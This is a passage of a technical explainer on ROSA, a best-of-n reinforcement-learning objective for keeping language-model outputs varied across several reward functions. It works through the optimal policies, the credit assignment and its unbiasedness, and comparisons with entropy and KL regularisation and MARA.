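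Mirroring people's preferences is a separate goal with its own methods. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls a policy "preference matching" if it produces each response with the probability that the reward model implies people would choose it. Its motivating example is a 51% to 49% split, where pure reward maximisation produces only the majority's response. With two attempts, the objective would reproduce that split exactly, but the policy matches the weights only when the weights are equal, when there are two reward functions and two attempts, or by numerical coincidence.

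GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small network with eight attempts and six reward functions, weighted 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. They report that the policy covers the peaks of these functions in proportion to their weights, but their own formula predicts a more even spread when all six peaks are far apart. It gives about 25% for the peak with the largest weight, 20% for each of the next two and 12% for each of the rest, so the largest probability is only about twice the smallest, although the largest weight is three times the smallest. The discrepancy is small here, but it grows with the number of attempts.

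The flattening occurs because repeated attempts at a common answer soon become redundant. Information theory has a similar result about guessing a secret when each guess must be independent of the earlier ones. *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) explains that the strategy with the fewest expected guesses picks each option with a probability proportional to the square root of its true probability. For a secret with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, guessing in proportion to these probabilities takes three guesses on average, as does guessing evenly, while the square-root rule takes 2.7. Unlike the best-of-n policy, the square-root rule never drops an option, because the guesser has to continue until the guess is right.

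### What a single draw loses

According to its abstract, ROSA provides diversity "without sacrificing expected reward". This is true when the answers have equal weights, because any mixture of them earns the maximum. When the weights differ, each answer's average reward is its weight, so putting any probability on a less popular answer lowers the expected reward of a single draw.

For two reward functions and two attempts, the loss has a simple form. If the more likely function has weight α, the single-draw reward falls from α to α² + (1 − α)², which is a loss of

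(1 − α) · (2α − 1).

The loss in single-draw reward is zero for an even split, because the answers have equal expected reward, and it is small when nearly everyone agrees. It is largest at α = 0.75, the example Nishimori and colleagues use to show that the optimum becomes random. At that value, the single-draw reward falls from 0.75 to 0.625, while the best-of-two score rises from 0.75 to 0.81.

The loss in single-draw reward can be much larger with more attempts. As n grows, the optimal policy approaches an even spread over all m answers, and the single-draw reward falls towards 1/m. Suppose 91% of users want one answer and nine other answers have 1% support each. With sixteen attempts, the optimal policy gives the popular answer only 32% of the time. Compared with always giving the popular answer, this raises the best-of-16 score from 0.91 to 0.97 but lowers the single-draw reward from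 0.91 to 0.29. That tradeoff could be reasonable if a program tests all sixteen responses, but a chatbot that shows only one would give most users an answer they don't want.

When only one response is needed, a developer can avoid some of this loss by taking the policy's most probable response instead of sampling. The formula gives more probability to likelier reward functions, so that response is still the best single guess. Nishimori and colleagues do this in their experiments with games, where the agent samples actions during training but takes the most probable one in testing. This is easy with a short list of actions, but a language model has far too many possible responses to list. After training with many attempts, the most probable response may also be only slightly more probable than the next. In the example with three answers and sixteen attempts, A has 37% and B has 34%.

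Even when the right answers have equal expected reward, the objective doesn't always rank policies by their expected reward, although GX-Chen and colleagues say that it does, unlike diversity bonuses. Suppose there are four attempts and two equally likely one-hot reward functions, one rewarding A and the other B. A policy that always gives A is always right and scores 0.5. A policy that gives A and B 16% of the time each, and a wrong answer the other 68%, scores 1 − 0.84⁴, which is just over 0.5, so it ranks higher under the objective.

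This doesn't affect the optimum, where wrong answers have no probability. Moving probability from a wrong answer to a right one always raises the score. But a training run that stops early could end with a policy that scores higher than the one it started from while being more varied and less accurate.

### Why the best policy has to be random

Mixing is a fairly inefficient way to cover several answers. With two equally likely one-hot reward functions and two independent attempts, the best policy scores 0.75 on average, while a coordinated pair of attempts would always score 1.

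Independent attempts all come from the same rule in the same situation, so only chance can make them differ.

Game theorists study the same problem in teams whose members all follow one strategy. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both drive to the same one. The best shared rule is for each taxi to toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Dividing 2 and 1.5 by the number of groups gives the 1 and 0.75 of the example with two reward functions.

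Emmons and colleagues prove that the best shared rule is an equilibrium, meaning that no taxi can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. If one taxi tosses a coin, the other earns the same whatever it does. But the taxis can do better by changing together in opposite directions. If one drives to work 55% of the time and the other 45%, the average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.505, and it keeps rising until the taxis always go to different places. Emmons and colleagues show that, outside degenerate cases, an optimum that involves coin tosses is never even locally the best once players can follow different rules.

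This suggests that numbering the attempts in a language model's prompt could, in principle, remove the need for randomness. "Attempt 1" and "attempt 2" would be different situations, so a deterministic policy could answer A in one and B in the other. Writing all the answers in one sequence has the same effect.

The case for tossing a coin also depends on one good attempt being enough. If each group in the taxi game is so large that it needs both taxis, tossing fair coins is the worst shared rule, and both taxis should always go to the same place.

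In *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009) studied, in a general setting, how much independence can reduce expected value. They define the correlation gap as the ratio between the highest expected value that random events can produce with given individual probabilities and the expected value they produce if they are independent. The gap is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, for quantities that never fall as more events happen and that gain less from each additional one. A later paper, *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (2026), describes the gap as the loss from imposing independence.

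The same limit holds for the best-of-n score. A policy can draw each of its n attempts independently and evenly from the best possible set of n coordinated answers. Whichever reward function applies, the policy then draws the best answer in the set at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is 75% for two attempts, 68% for four and 65% for ten, and it never falls below 63%. So if no reward is negative, the optimal independent policy earns at least 63% of what coordinated attempts could.

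Extra attempts can make up the difference. With ten equally likely answers, ten coordinated attempts cover every one, while it takes 29 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of including the answer a given user wants. Whether the larger number matters depends mostly on how easy it is to generate attempts and pick out the good ones.

Making the attempts independent can also change who gets their answer. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, three coordinated attempts would give everyone their answer, but the best policy for three independent attempts never produces C's. Negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes similar ones less likely, is also useful for collecting preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) uses it to build a dataset in which people choose between several model responses, because people can't express a preference for something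 that none of the responses offers.

### What the formula assumes

The theorems assume that each reward function is one-hot and rewards a different answer. They also assume that the policy can represent any probability distribution over answers, which a real language model can only approximate. The objective still makes sense without these conditions, but the optimal policy can look quite different.

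If two reward functions reward the same answer, their weights add up. Suppose three reward functions are equally likely to be right, and two of them reward A while the third rewards B. A then has a weight of 2/3, and the best policy for two attempts gives it 67% of the time. Equal weights on reward functions can therefore lead to unequal probabilities for answers, and a designer who adds near copies of a reward function raises the probability of the answer it rewards.

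A reward function may also accept many answers, as when GX-Chen and colleagues reward any correct solution within a certain range of lengths. If no answer satisfies more than one function, the formula applies to groups of answers instead of single answers. With four equally likely length ranges, each range should get 25% of the probability. All correct solutions within a range still tie, so the policy can still drift towards a single answer in each range.

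If the answers that different users accept overlap, a deterministic policy can be optimal even though the users' reward functions differ. For example, if one user accepts A or C and another accepts B or C, always giving C satisfies both.

The size of the rewards matters as much as their probability. If two equally likely one-hot functions give rewards of 10 and 1, the best policy is the same as if both gave a reward of 1 and their probabilities were 10/11 and 1/11. With two attempts, that policy gives the first function's rewarded answer 91% of the time and the second's 9% of the time.

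In *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits*, Tong, Komiyama and colleagues (2026) prove a more general condition for graded rewards. An action's expected improvement is the average amount by which an attempt using it beats the best of the other n − 1 attempts. At the optimum, every action the policy uses has the same expected improvement, and no unused action has a higher one. They also prove that the objective is concave for every n ≥ 2, so any policy that meets this condition is optimal.

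This explains why a compromise can take most of the probability. In the earlier example of two types of user and a compromise worth 0.9 to both, the best policy for two attempts gives the compromise 80% of the time and each favourite 10% of the time. Suppose the second attempt is one of the favourites. For the half of users who like it, it improves on the other favourite by 1 and on the compromise by 0.1, so its expected improvement is

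½ · (0.1 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.1) = 0.09.

A compromise as the second attempt helps only if the first attempt was the favourite that the user dislikes. This happens 10% of the time and gains 0.9, so the expected gain is also 0.09. If the compromise is worth v to everyone instead of 0.9, the same calculation shows that the optimal policy chooses it with probability 2v − 1. The policy chooses a compromise worth 0.75 half the time and never chooses one worth 0.5 or less.

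## How the training algorithm works

ROSA trains by ordinary policy gradient with one change. It multiplies each response's gradient by the amount the response adds to the best score in its set, averaged over the reward functions, rather than by the response's own reward (usually minus an average). A response that duplicates another adds nothing, so the update doesn't reinforce it.

### One update, step by step

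For one prompt x, the update of GX-Chen and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Draw n responses, y₁ to yₙ, independently from the current policy.
2. Score every response under every reward function, R₁ to Rₘ.
3. Under each reward function, credit each response with the best score in the set minus the best score the set would have without that response.
4. Average each response's credits over the reward functions, weighting each function by its probability αₖ.
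5. Change the parameters so that each response becomes more probable in proportion to its average credit.

In symbols, the credit of response i under reward function k is

Aᵢₖ = max Rₖ(yⱼ) over all j − max Rₖ(yⱼ) over j ≠ i,

and the step is

Σᵢ (Σₖ αₖ · Aᵢₖ) · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x).

If the program draws only a few of the reward functions at random for each update, it takes a plain average over those.

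Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, used this credit with a single reward function, and ROSA extends it to many. They point out that removing a response lowers the best score only if no other response scored as high. So at most one response per reward function gets credit, and its credit is the gap between the best and second-best scores.

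Suppose the policy gives response A 50% of the time, B 25% and C 25%, and two reward functions are equally likely. R₁ gives 1 to A and 0 to the others, and R₂ gives 1 to B and 0 to the others. The program draws four responses: A, A, B and C.

Under R₁ the best score is 1. Removing either A leaves it at 1 because the other A remains, so neither gets credit. Under R₂ the best score is 1 with B and 0 without it, so B gets a credit of 1. C gets no credit under either function. Averaging over the two functions gives B a credit of 0.5 and the other three responses 0.

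If each response has one adjustable score that determines its probability, and the learning rate is 1, the update raises B's score by 0.5 · (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. It lowers the other scores in proportion to their probabilities, A's by 0.25 and C's by 0.125. A goes from being twice as likely as B to 1.07 times as likely. With the same four responses, ordinary policy gradient on the average reward, with the group's average subtracted, would have made A 2.27 times as likely as B, because it reinforces A twice and B once.

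With graded rewards, a partial score for C would also reduce B's credit. If C had scored 0.6 under R₂, B would have improved on it by only 0.4, and B's average credit would have been 0.2.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

Each update uses a gradient estimate that depends on which responses are sampled. The estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true gradient of the objective.

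Start by treating the whole set of n responses as one big action. Its reward, g, is the best score in the set, averaged over the reward functions. The objective J is then the sum, over all possible sets, of the probability P of the set times g. Only P depends on the parameters, and ∇P = P · ∇ log P, so the gradient of J is the average of g · ∇ log P. The draws are independent, so P is a product of n probabilities and its logarithm is a sum:

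∇J = E [ g(y₁, …, yₙ) · Σᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) ].

This estimate is already unbiased, but it is crude. In the example, g is 1, so all four responses get the same weight, including C, which no reward function rewards. The errors cancel across many draws, but Tang and colleagues note that the estimate's variance grows in proportion to n.

Subtracting something from g reduces the noise. Let b be any number that depends only on the other n − 1 responses. Because yᵢ is independent of them, the average of b · ∇ log π(yᵢ) is b times the average of ∇ log π(yᵢ), and that average is

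Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their total is zero. Subtracting b therefore changes individual updates but not their average. The best score among the responses other than yᵢ can serve as b because it doesn't depend on yᵢ, and it can be different for each response. Using a number that depends on yᵢ's own score would generally change the average.

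The result also agrees with the formulas for the optimum. Suppose one reward function, with weight α, rewards only A, and the policy gives A with probability p. An A earns credit when none of the other n − 1 responses is an A, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summed over n draws, the average push on A's probability is n · α · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the rate at which the objective rises with p. For graded rewards, the average credit is the expected improvement defined earlier, which the ReMax algorithm estimates in a different way.

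The derivation requires the responses to be independent, but they need not come from the same policy. In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) train five policies, each of which contributes one response. The policies share one language model and differ only in small sets of added weights. On sudoku puzzles, the chance that at least one of five responses was right was 80.3%, compared with 74.2% when all five came from a single policy. Of the puzzles, 44% were solved by exactly one of the five policies and only 6% by all five. The paper uses one reward function, but separate policies would also let ROSA cover several answers without relying on chance.

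The guarantee holds for a single step on fresh responses. In their mathematics experiment on answer lengths, GX-Chen and colleagues took four gradient steps on each batch, with GRPO-style limits on the size of the change and a small KL penalty, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

### When two responses succeed

A drawback of denying credit to duplicates is that a reward function gives no credit to any response once two responses in the set satisfy it. Suppose the set is A, A, B, B and four Cs, and the Cs are wrong. Every credit is zero, so the policy doesn't change even though half the responses are wrong.

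With one-hot rewards, a function gives credit only when exactly one of the n responses satisfies it, which has probability

n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

For eight responses, this is 39% when p is one eighth, 27% when p is a quarter, 3% when p is a half and less than one in a million when p is 0.9. The peak is at p = 1/n, so Tang and colleagues expect the densest signal from problems that the model solves about once per set. Learning is slow on problems that are still too hard, and it slows on easier problems as the policy improves. GX-Chen and colleagues consider some slowing desirable near a good policy, but too much can hold up training before the policy becomes good.

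Another limitation is that the credit is never negative, so a wrong response loses probability only when a right one gains it. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, varied the balance between raising successes and lowering failures while training language models on programming problems. Putting more weight on successes made the policy's randomness collapse. Their experiment used one reward function and did not exclude duplicates, so it only suggests that ROSA might have the same problem.

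The results of Tang and colleagues show both sides. They trained Llama models directly for pass@k. On the MATH problem set, the 8-billion-parameter model gained slightly over ordinary training when four tries counted. The 70-billion-parameter model gained no clear advantage, probably because it already solved about 90% of the training problems within four tries and so produced little signal. Competitive programming was harder, and there the gains were large. On the validation problems of CodeContests, the 70-billion-parameter model gave these results:

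| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 24.6% | 32.9% | 38.1% |
| Best of eight | 21.7% | 42.2% | 54.9% |

A deterministic policy can still maximise both objectives, so the gain at 100 tries probably comes from the fading credit. Once the model solves a problem several times per set, training on that problem no longer pushes it towards one solution.

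### Choosing the number of attempts

With equally likely one-hot reward functions, the optimal policy is the same even spread for every n above one, so the developer can choose n for speed of learning. GX-Chen and colleagues base their advice about n on the curvature of the objective at this optimum. The higher the curvature, the more strongly training pulls the policy back after a small departure from the even spread.

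The objective is J = (1/m) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]. Differentiating twice with respect to pᵢ, and then setting pᵢ to its optimal value of 1/m, gives

−(n(n − 1)/m) · (1 − 1/m)ⁿ⁻².

Lemma 3.3 of the paper gives the same expression without the division by m, evidently by mistake, since the objective in the proof includes it. The missing factor doesn't affect which n is best for a given m, but it does affect the curvature at n = 2, which the paper says has size 2 for every m. The correct size is 2/m, so the pull from scoring pairs weakens as the number of reward functions grows.

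Going from n to n + 1 attempts multiplies the curvature by

(n + 1)/(n − 1) · (1 − 1/m).

This factor is above 1 when n is less than 2m − 1, exactly 1 when n equals 2m − 1, and below 1 after that. The curvature therefore peaks at n = 2m − 1 and n = 2m, which tie. For four reward functions, its size is:

| Attempts scored together | Curvature | Curvature per response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
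| 4 | 1.69 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 2.49 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

When there are many more attempts than reward functions, the objective is nearly flat well before the optimum. For example, suppose there are four reward functions, and a policy is wrong half the time and otherwise spreads evenly over the four right answers. With 64 attempts it already scores 0.9998 out of 1, so removing the errors would barely raise its score.

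GX-Chen and colleagues suggest choosing n between 2 and 2m when m is known. The lower half of that range may often be better, because generating responses takes time and the curvature per response peaks at n = m and n = m + 1. Curvature also doesn't measure noise. The experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a gradient that is larger everywhere doesn't by itself make learning faster.

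Training with one reward function provides some evidence for using small sets. Decugis and colleagues got the best pass@100 when their weighting emphasised problems that the model solved on 25% to 40% of tries. The leave-one-out credit peaks in that range when n is three or four, far below the 100 tries allowed in the test. But the comparison is only a rough one, because their weightings also lowered the probability of failures.

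Training can still work when n is above the guideline value. GX-Chen and colleagues used n = 8 for four ranges of answer length, which is the peak. For the two opposed reward functions, they used n = 16, although the peak is at three or four, and the policy still learned to satisfy both functions.

### Drawing more responses than the objective scores together

The algorithm can draw more responses than it scores together. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) draws a larger group of N responses, forms every possible set of n from it, and averages each response's credit over the sets. This average is still unbiased and is less noisy than the credit from a single set.

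Scoring smaller sets also restores some of the missing signal. Suppose three of eight responses satisfy a reward function. Scored as one set of eight, they get no credit because none is the only success. Scored in pairs, each successful response is the only success in five of the 28 possible pairs, so it gets a credit of 5/28, or about 0.18. After sorting the scores, the program can compute all the credits with a simple formula instead of going through the sets one by one. The sorting takes most of the time.

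The method of Tang and colleagues is the special case in which N equals n, and Walder and Karkhanis compared the two with 16 responses per problem. They trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning:

| Training | Training puzzles solved at least once | pass@1 on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 12% | 2% |
| One set of 16 | 22% | 6% |
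| All sets of 8 | 84% | 27% |

The differences were much smaller on mathematics. Compared with ordinary training, sets of eight raised pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% and lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. The effect on the puzzles was probably large because the model rarely solved them at first, so any improvement in exploration was valuable.

Walder and Karkhanis also changed n during training. They started with sets of eight and switched to single responses after 1,500 steps, which kept pass@1 as high as in ordinary training and still improved pass@k. This schedule would be risky for ROSA, because training on single responses restores the ordinary objective, which gives no incentive for variety.

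Averaging over sets also works in ROSA without modification, because the program can average separately for each reward function. A developer could draw 16 responses and score them in sets of four.

### Centring the credit

Policy-gradient methods usually work better when the weights in a group add up to zero, so that some responses become more likely and others less likely. Adding the same constant to every weight doesn't change the gradient on average, but it adds noise. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that if nothing is subtracted from the weights, Walder and Karkhanis's pass@k estimate gives positive weight to some incorrect responses, though it is still correct on average. Walder and Karkhanis's leave-one-out version gives incorrect responses zero weight, which is better, but the total is still positive.

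Tang and colleagues tested a remedy that subtracts the average credit from every response, and showed that it changes the objective because the average includes the response's own credit. The new objective is the average of the best scores in the n sets that each leave out one response. Since all the responses come from the same policy, this is the expected best score among n − 1 responses.

The change from best-of-eight to best-of-seven hardly matters, but with only two attempts the objective becomes the expected reward of a single response, which removes the incentive for variety. A developer could cause this by accident by training on groups of two and feeding ROSA's credits into an unmodified GRPO program. GRPO subtracts the group's average from whatever rewards it receives, so the result would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

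Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, showed how to centre the credits without changing the objective. For each response, the program removes that response from the group, recomputes the credits of the others, and subtracts their average from the removed response's credit. This average does not depend on the removed response's score, and the centred credits add up to exactly zero in every group. The method requires drawing at least one more response than the objective scores together.

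In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, an estimate of the gradient's variance at the end of training was 77% lower with the centred version than with Walder and Karkhanis's version. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the centred version's pass@256 was 2.4% higher on that model and 5.2% higher on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both versions used sets of two. These experiments had a single reward function, but the same subtraction is valid for each of ROSA's reward functions.

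### Other ways to score a set

ROSA can use rules other than the best score. When rewards are 0 or 1, any rule that ignores the order of the responses depends only on s, the number of successes in the set. GX-Chen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that the even spread is optimal for every rule that is strictly increasing and strictly concave in s, given equally likely one-hot reward functions with different answers. Strictly concave means each additional success adds less than the one before.

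The proof looks at what happens when the policy gives answer i slightly more often. The score f(s) then rises at the rate

(n/m) · E [ f(S + 1) − f(S) ],

where S is the number of successes among the other n − 1 responses. The more often the policy gives answer i, the larger S tends to be, and the less another success adds. So the rate falls as pᵢ rises. At the optimum the rates have to be equal, and therefore so do the probabilities.

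Taking the maximum gives 0 for no successes and 1 for any other number, so it stops increasing after the first success and doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore prove its optimum separately. The argument above still works for the maximum if it is relaxed to require only that the additional gain shrinks somewhere and never grows, because the gain drops from 1 to 0 after the first success. For the mean, every success adds the same 1/n, so the gain never shrinks and the answers tie, as in ordinary policy gradient.

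Their main alternative is the softmax rule, a weighted average of the scores in which a response with score r has a weight proportional to eʳ. For rewards of 0 and 1, the set's score is

s · e / (s · e + n − s), where e ≈ 2.718.

A set of eight responses scores 0.28 with one success, 0.48 with two, 0.73 with four and 1 with eight. A second success still raises the score, and a failure now lowers it, so a response's credit can be negative. The example from the beginning of the section, with the responses A, A, B and C, shows how the three rules compare. Each credit is the set's score minus its score without the response, averaged over the two reward functions.

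| Response | Mean | Maximum | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.042 | 0 | 0.027 |
| A | 0.042 | 0 | 0.027 |
| B | 0.042 | 0.500 | 0.181 |
| C | −0.125 | 0 | −0.107 |

The mean treats A and B alike, while the maximum credits only B. The softmax rule gives B the most credit, gives each A a little, and lowers C directly. Multiplying all the rewards by a large constant before computing the weights moves the softmax rule towards the maximum, and multiplying them by a small one moves it towards the mean.

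The softmax rule gives a denser signal, but when the reward functions are not equally likely, it can lead the optimal policy to drop the less popular answer. GX-Chen and colleagues give no formula for the softmax optimum in that case, but it can be worked out for two functions and two attempts. The first success adds 0.73 to the reward and the second adds 0.27. If 60% of users want answer A and 40% want answer B, the optimal policy gives A 72% of the time, compared with 60% under the maximum. If more than 73% want A, the optimal policy gives A every time. With eight attempts, this threshold rises to about 85%. Under the maximum, the optimal policy never drops either of two answers, so the softmax rule is riskier for a developer who wants to protect small minorities.

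Mahajan and colleagues use yet another way of getting a denser signal. Their program picks one of the best-scoring responses at random and credits it with its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight responses are right, one of them gets 0.75. This is a biased estimate of the best-of-n gradient, but in their sudoku experiment it worked better than the leave-one-out credit. For rewards of 0 and 1, its average step raises the sum

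pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@n/n.

If ROSA applied this rule to equally likely one-hot functions, the even spread would be optimal for every term of the sum, so the bias would not change the solution that training should reach.

### Computing cost

For language models, ROSA adds little computation if the reward functions are quick to evaluate. GRPO already generates several responses per prompt, and this usually takes most of the compute. When ROSA uses the maximum, calculating the credit requires only the two highest scores under each reward function.

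The additional computation is in scoring, because n responses and m reward functions require n · m scores. Scoring adds almost no computation when the functions are variations on one check. The four length ranges, for instance, need one test of correctness and one character count per response. If each function is a separate large reward model, the program must either run all m models on every response or sample a few of them for each update and accept more noise.

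Drawing the responses separately also lets the program generate them in parallel and credit each one individually, whereas VPO assigns a single credit to a whole sequence of answers.

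## How this compares with entropy bonuses, KL penalties and diversity bonuses

Most other methods for keeping a policy varied use a single reward function and add a term to the objective. The three-action example from the beginning, where A and B earn 1 and C earns 0, is a useful test of these methods. ROSA's optimum is 50% A, 50% B and no C when the one-hot reward functions for A and B are equally likely.

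### Entropy regularisation

Entropy measures how random a policy is. It is zero for a deterministic policy and highest when all actions are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds it to the expected reward:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · R(y) + τ · H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y).

The temperature τ sets how strongly the objective rewards randomness. The optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(R(y)/τ). At a temperature of 0.5, A and B get 47% each and C gets 6%. C's share never reaches zero, but at a temperature of 0.1 it is only 0.002%. A low temperature therefore works well for three actions and an exact tie.

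A low temperature also magnifies small differences in reward. If B is worth 0.9 instead of 1, A is 2.7 times as likely as B at a temperature of 0.1 and 22,000 times as likely at 0.01.

This problem is worse for language models because they have so many possible wrong answers. There are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. If two of them are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the temperature has to be below about 0.0009 before the optimal policy gives a correct response even half the time. At that temperature, a response with reward 0.99 is about 100,000 times less likely than one with reward 1. So no temperature makes wrong answers rare while keeping responses with nearly equal rewards about equally likely.

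GX-Chen and colleagues saw both problems in a small experiment with six weighted reward functions. With a weak entropy bonus, the policy settled on the reward functions with the most weight. With a strong bonus, it covered more of them but also chose many actions that were bad under all six.

### When an entropy bonus is the right answer

Entropy regularisation gives exactly the right policy for some problems, including some with uncertain rewards. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, describe a doctor who doesn't know which illness a patient has and prescribes one treatment after another until something works. The doctor wants to keep the number of visits low.

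In the formal version, one hidden target counts as success, and the agent has a belief p(y) about which it is. The target and the policy both stay fixed across tries, so the agent learns nothing from failures. If the policy picks y with probability π(y), the expected number of tries to hit a target y is 1/π(y). The average of this number over the belief is lowest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y), which is also the rule for guessing a secret with independent guesses.

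Entropy regularisation with a temperature of 1 and a reward of ½ · log p(y) produces this policy. For tasks with many steps, some policy must also be able to produce whole episodes in the required proportions.

The condition on the reward is demanding. An action with no chance of success needs a reward of minus infinity. Suppose the beliefs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three actions and zero for a hundred others. If a developer used these beliefs as the rewards, at a temperature of 1, the resulting policy would choose hopeless actions 96% of the time. Any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal under entropy regularisation for some reward, namely the logarithm of its own probabilities. The result therefore shows that an entropy bonus can produce the right policy, but only if the developer puts the uncertainty into the reward by hand.

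Their other defence assumes an adversary who picks the reward function after seeing the policy. Mixing can then be optimal even with a single attempt. If the adversary can choose between a one-hot reward for A and one for B, always giving A earns 0 in the worst case, while an even split earns 0.5. The averaging argument that makes a fixed choice optimal doesn't apply, because the reward function depends on the policy.

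Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, give the exact set of reward functions that an entropy bonus guards against. They assume a temperature of 1, finite rewards and a policy that gives every action some probability. In a single situation with a finite list of actions, the adversary may replace the reward R with any R′ that satisfies

log Σ exp(R(y) − R′(y)) ≤ ε, with the sum running over all actions y.

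When an episode has many steps, the limit applies to the total of such terms over the episode, averaged over the states the policy visits. The theorem is that the worst-case reward equals the entropy-regularised objective for some positive ε. In the one-step case, the two are equal at ε = 0, and a larger ε lowers every policy's worst case by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

In their example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. The entropy-regularised policy picks the better action 73% of the time and earns 2.31 against the worst R′ with ε = 0, while always picking the better action earns only 2. But at ε = 0 the adversary can only raise rewards, and it raises them least for the actions that the policy uses most. This is a rather different threat from a reward model that gives a bad answer a high score.

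The 2021 paper also covers changes in how the environment responds to actions. The guarantee for these changes requires positive rewards and a finite amount of randomness in the environment. The developer also has to train on a more pessimistic reward, which is the logarithm of the original reward, divided by the number of steps, plus the entropy of the next situation. The regularised objective then gives a lower bound on worst-case performance.

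In a simulated task of putting a peg into a hole, a policy trained in the ordinary way always took the same route, while a policy trained with an entropy bonus took many. When an adversary moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with the bonus still succeeded. Neither policy succeeded when the hole moved farther. Eysenbach and Levine found that this robustness requires a fairly large entropy bonus.

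### KL penalties keep the old proportions

With a KL penalty of weight β towards a reference model π_ref, usually the original model, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β). An entropy bonus is the special case where the reference model gives every response the same probability. A language model rarely produces gibberish, so using one as the reference largely solves the problem of the 10⁵⁰⁰ wrong answers.

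A KL penalty does not solve the problem of ties. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two responses have equal rewards, the exponential terms cancel and the ratio of their optimal probabilities is the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives A 45% of the time, B 5% and C 50%, and that A and B each earn a reward 1 higher than C's. With the penalty's weight β = 1, the optimal policy gives A 66%, B 7% and C 27%. With β = 0.1, it gives A 90%, B 10% and C almost nothing. A remains nine times as likely as B whatever the value of β.

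*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. If A and B have equal rewards, the evidence doesn't favour either, so the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model.

When rewards differ, a weak penalty has the same effect as a low temperature. With a reward difference of 0.1 and a penalty weight of β = 0.001, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues call a common setting, the better of two initially equally likely responses becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse, but only in the sense that every action keeps a probability above zero, even if that probability is as small as one part in 10⁴³.

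A real model may also fail to reach this optimum. Dymetman argues that when a model has limited flexibility, a small β makes accuracy count for much more than closeness to the reference model. If two right answers are equally likely in the reference model, dropping one of them raises the divergence by log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.01, a policy that collapses to one answer scores higher than the varied policy if it is 0.7 percentage points more accurate. With β = 0.001, a lead of 0.07 points is enough.

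### MARA

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues propose a small change to the reward, which they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for what counts as a good response. In each batch, the program picks the good response z that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every good response y the reward

R(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).

The extra term cancels the reference model's preference, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the 9 to 1 example with β = 0.1, B's reward rises from 1 to 1.22. Responses below the threshold keep their original reward.

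To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2, with both counted as correct. Under the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often. The formula for the optimum predicts that the original odds survive, so it can't fully explain the collapse under the ordinary penalty. The rest presumably came from the drift during training described earlier.

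The gains were smaller on open-ended chat, where the reward came from a model of human preferences. An outside reward model scored responses at 1.32 for GRPO, 1.45 for MARA and 1.60 for MARA with a variant of the penalty. The number of distinct kinds of response per prompt was 3.96, 4.14 and 4.62 respectively, with standard errors of about 0.25, so only the variant shows a clear gain in variety. In a drug-design task, MARA found 1,796 distinct molecules above the stricter score threshold, compared with 1,614 for an established method, but the broader measures of chemical diversity hardly changed.

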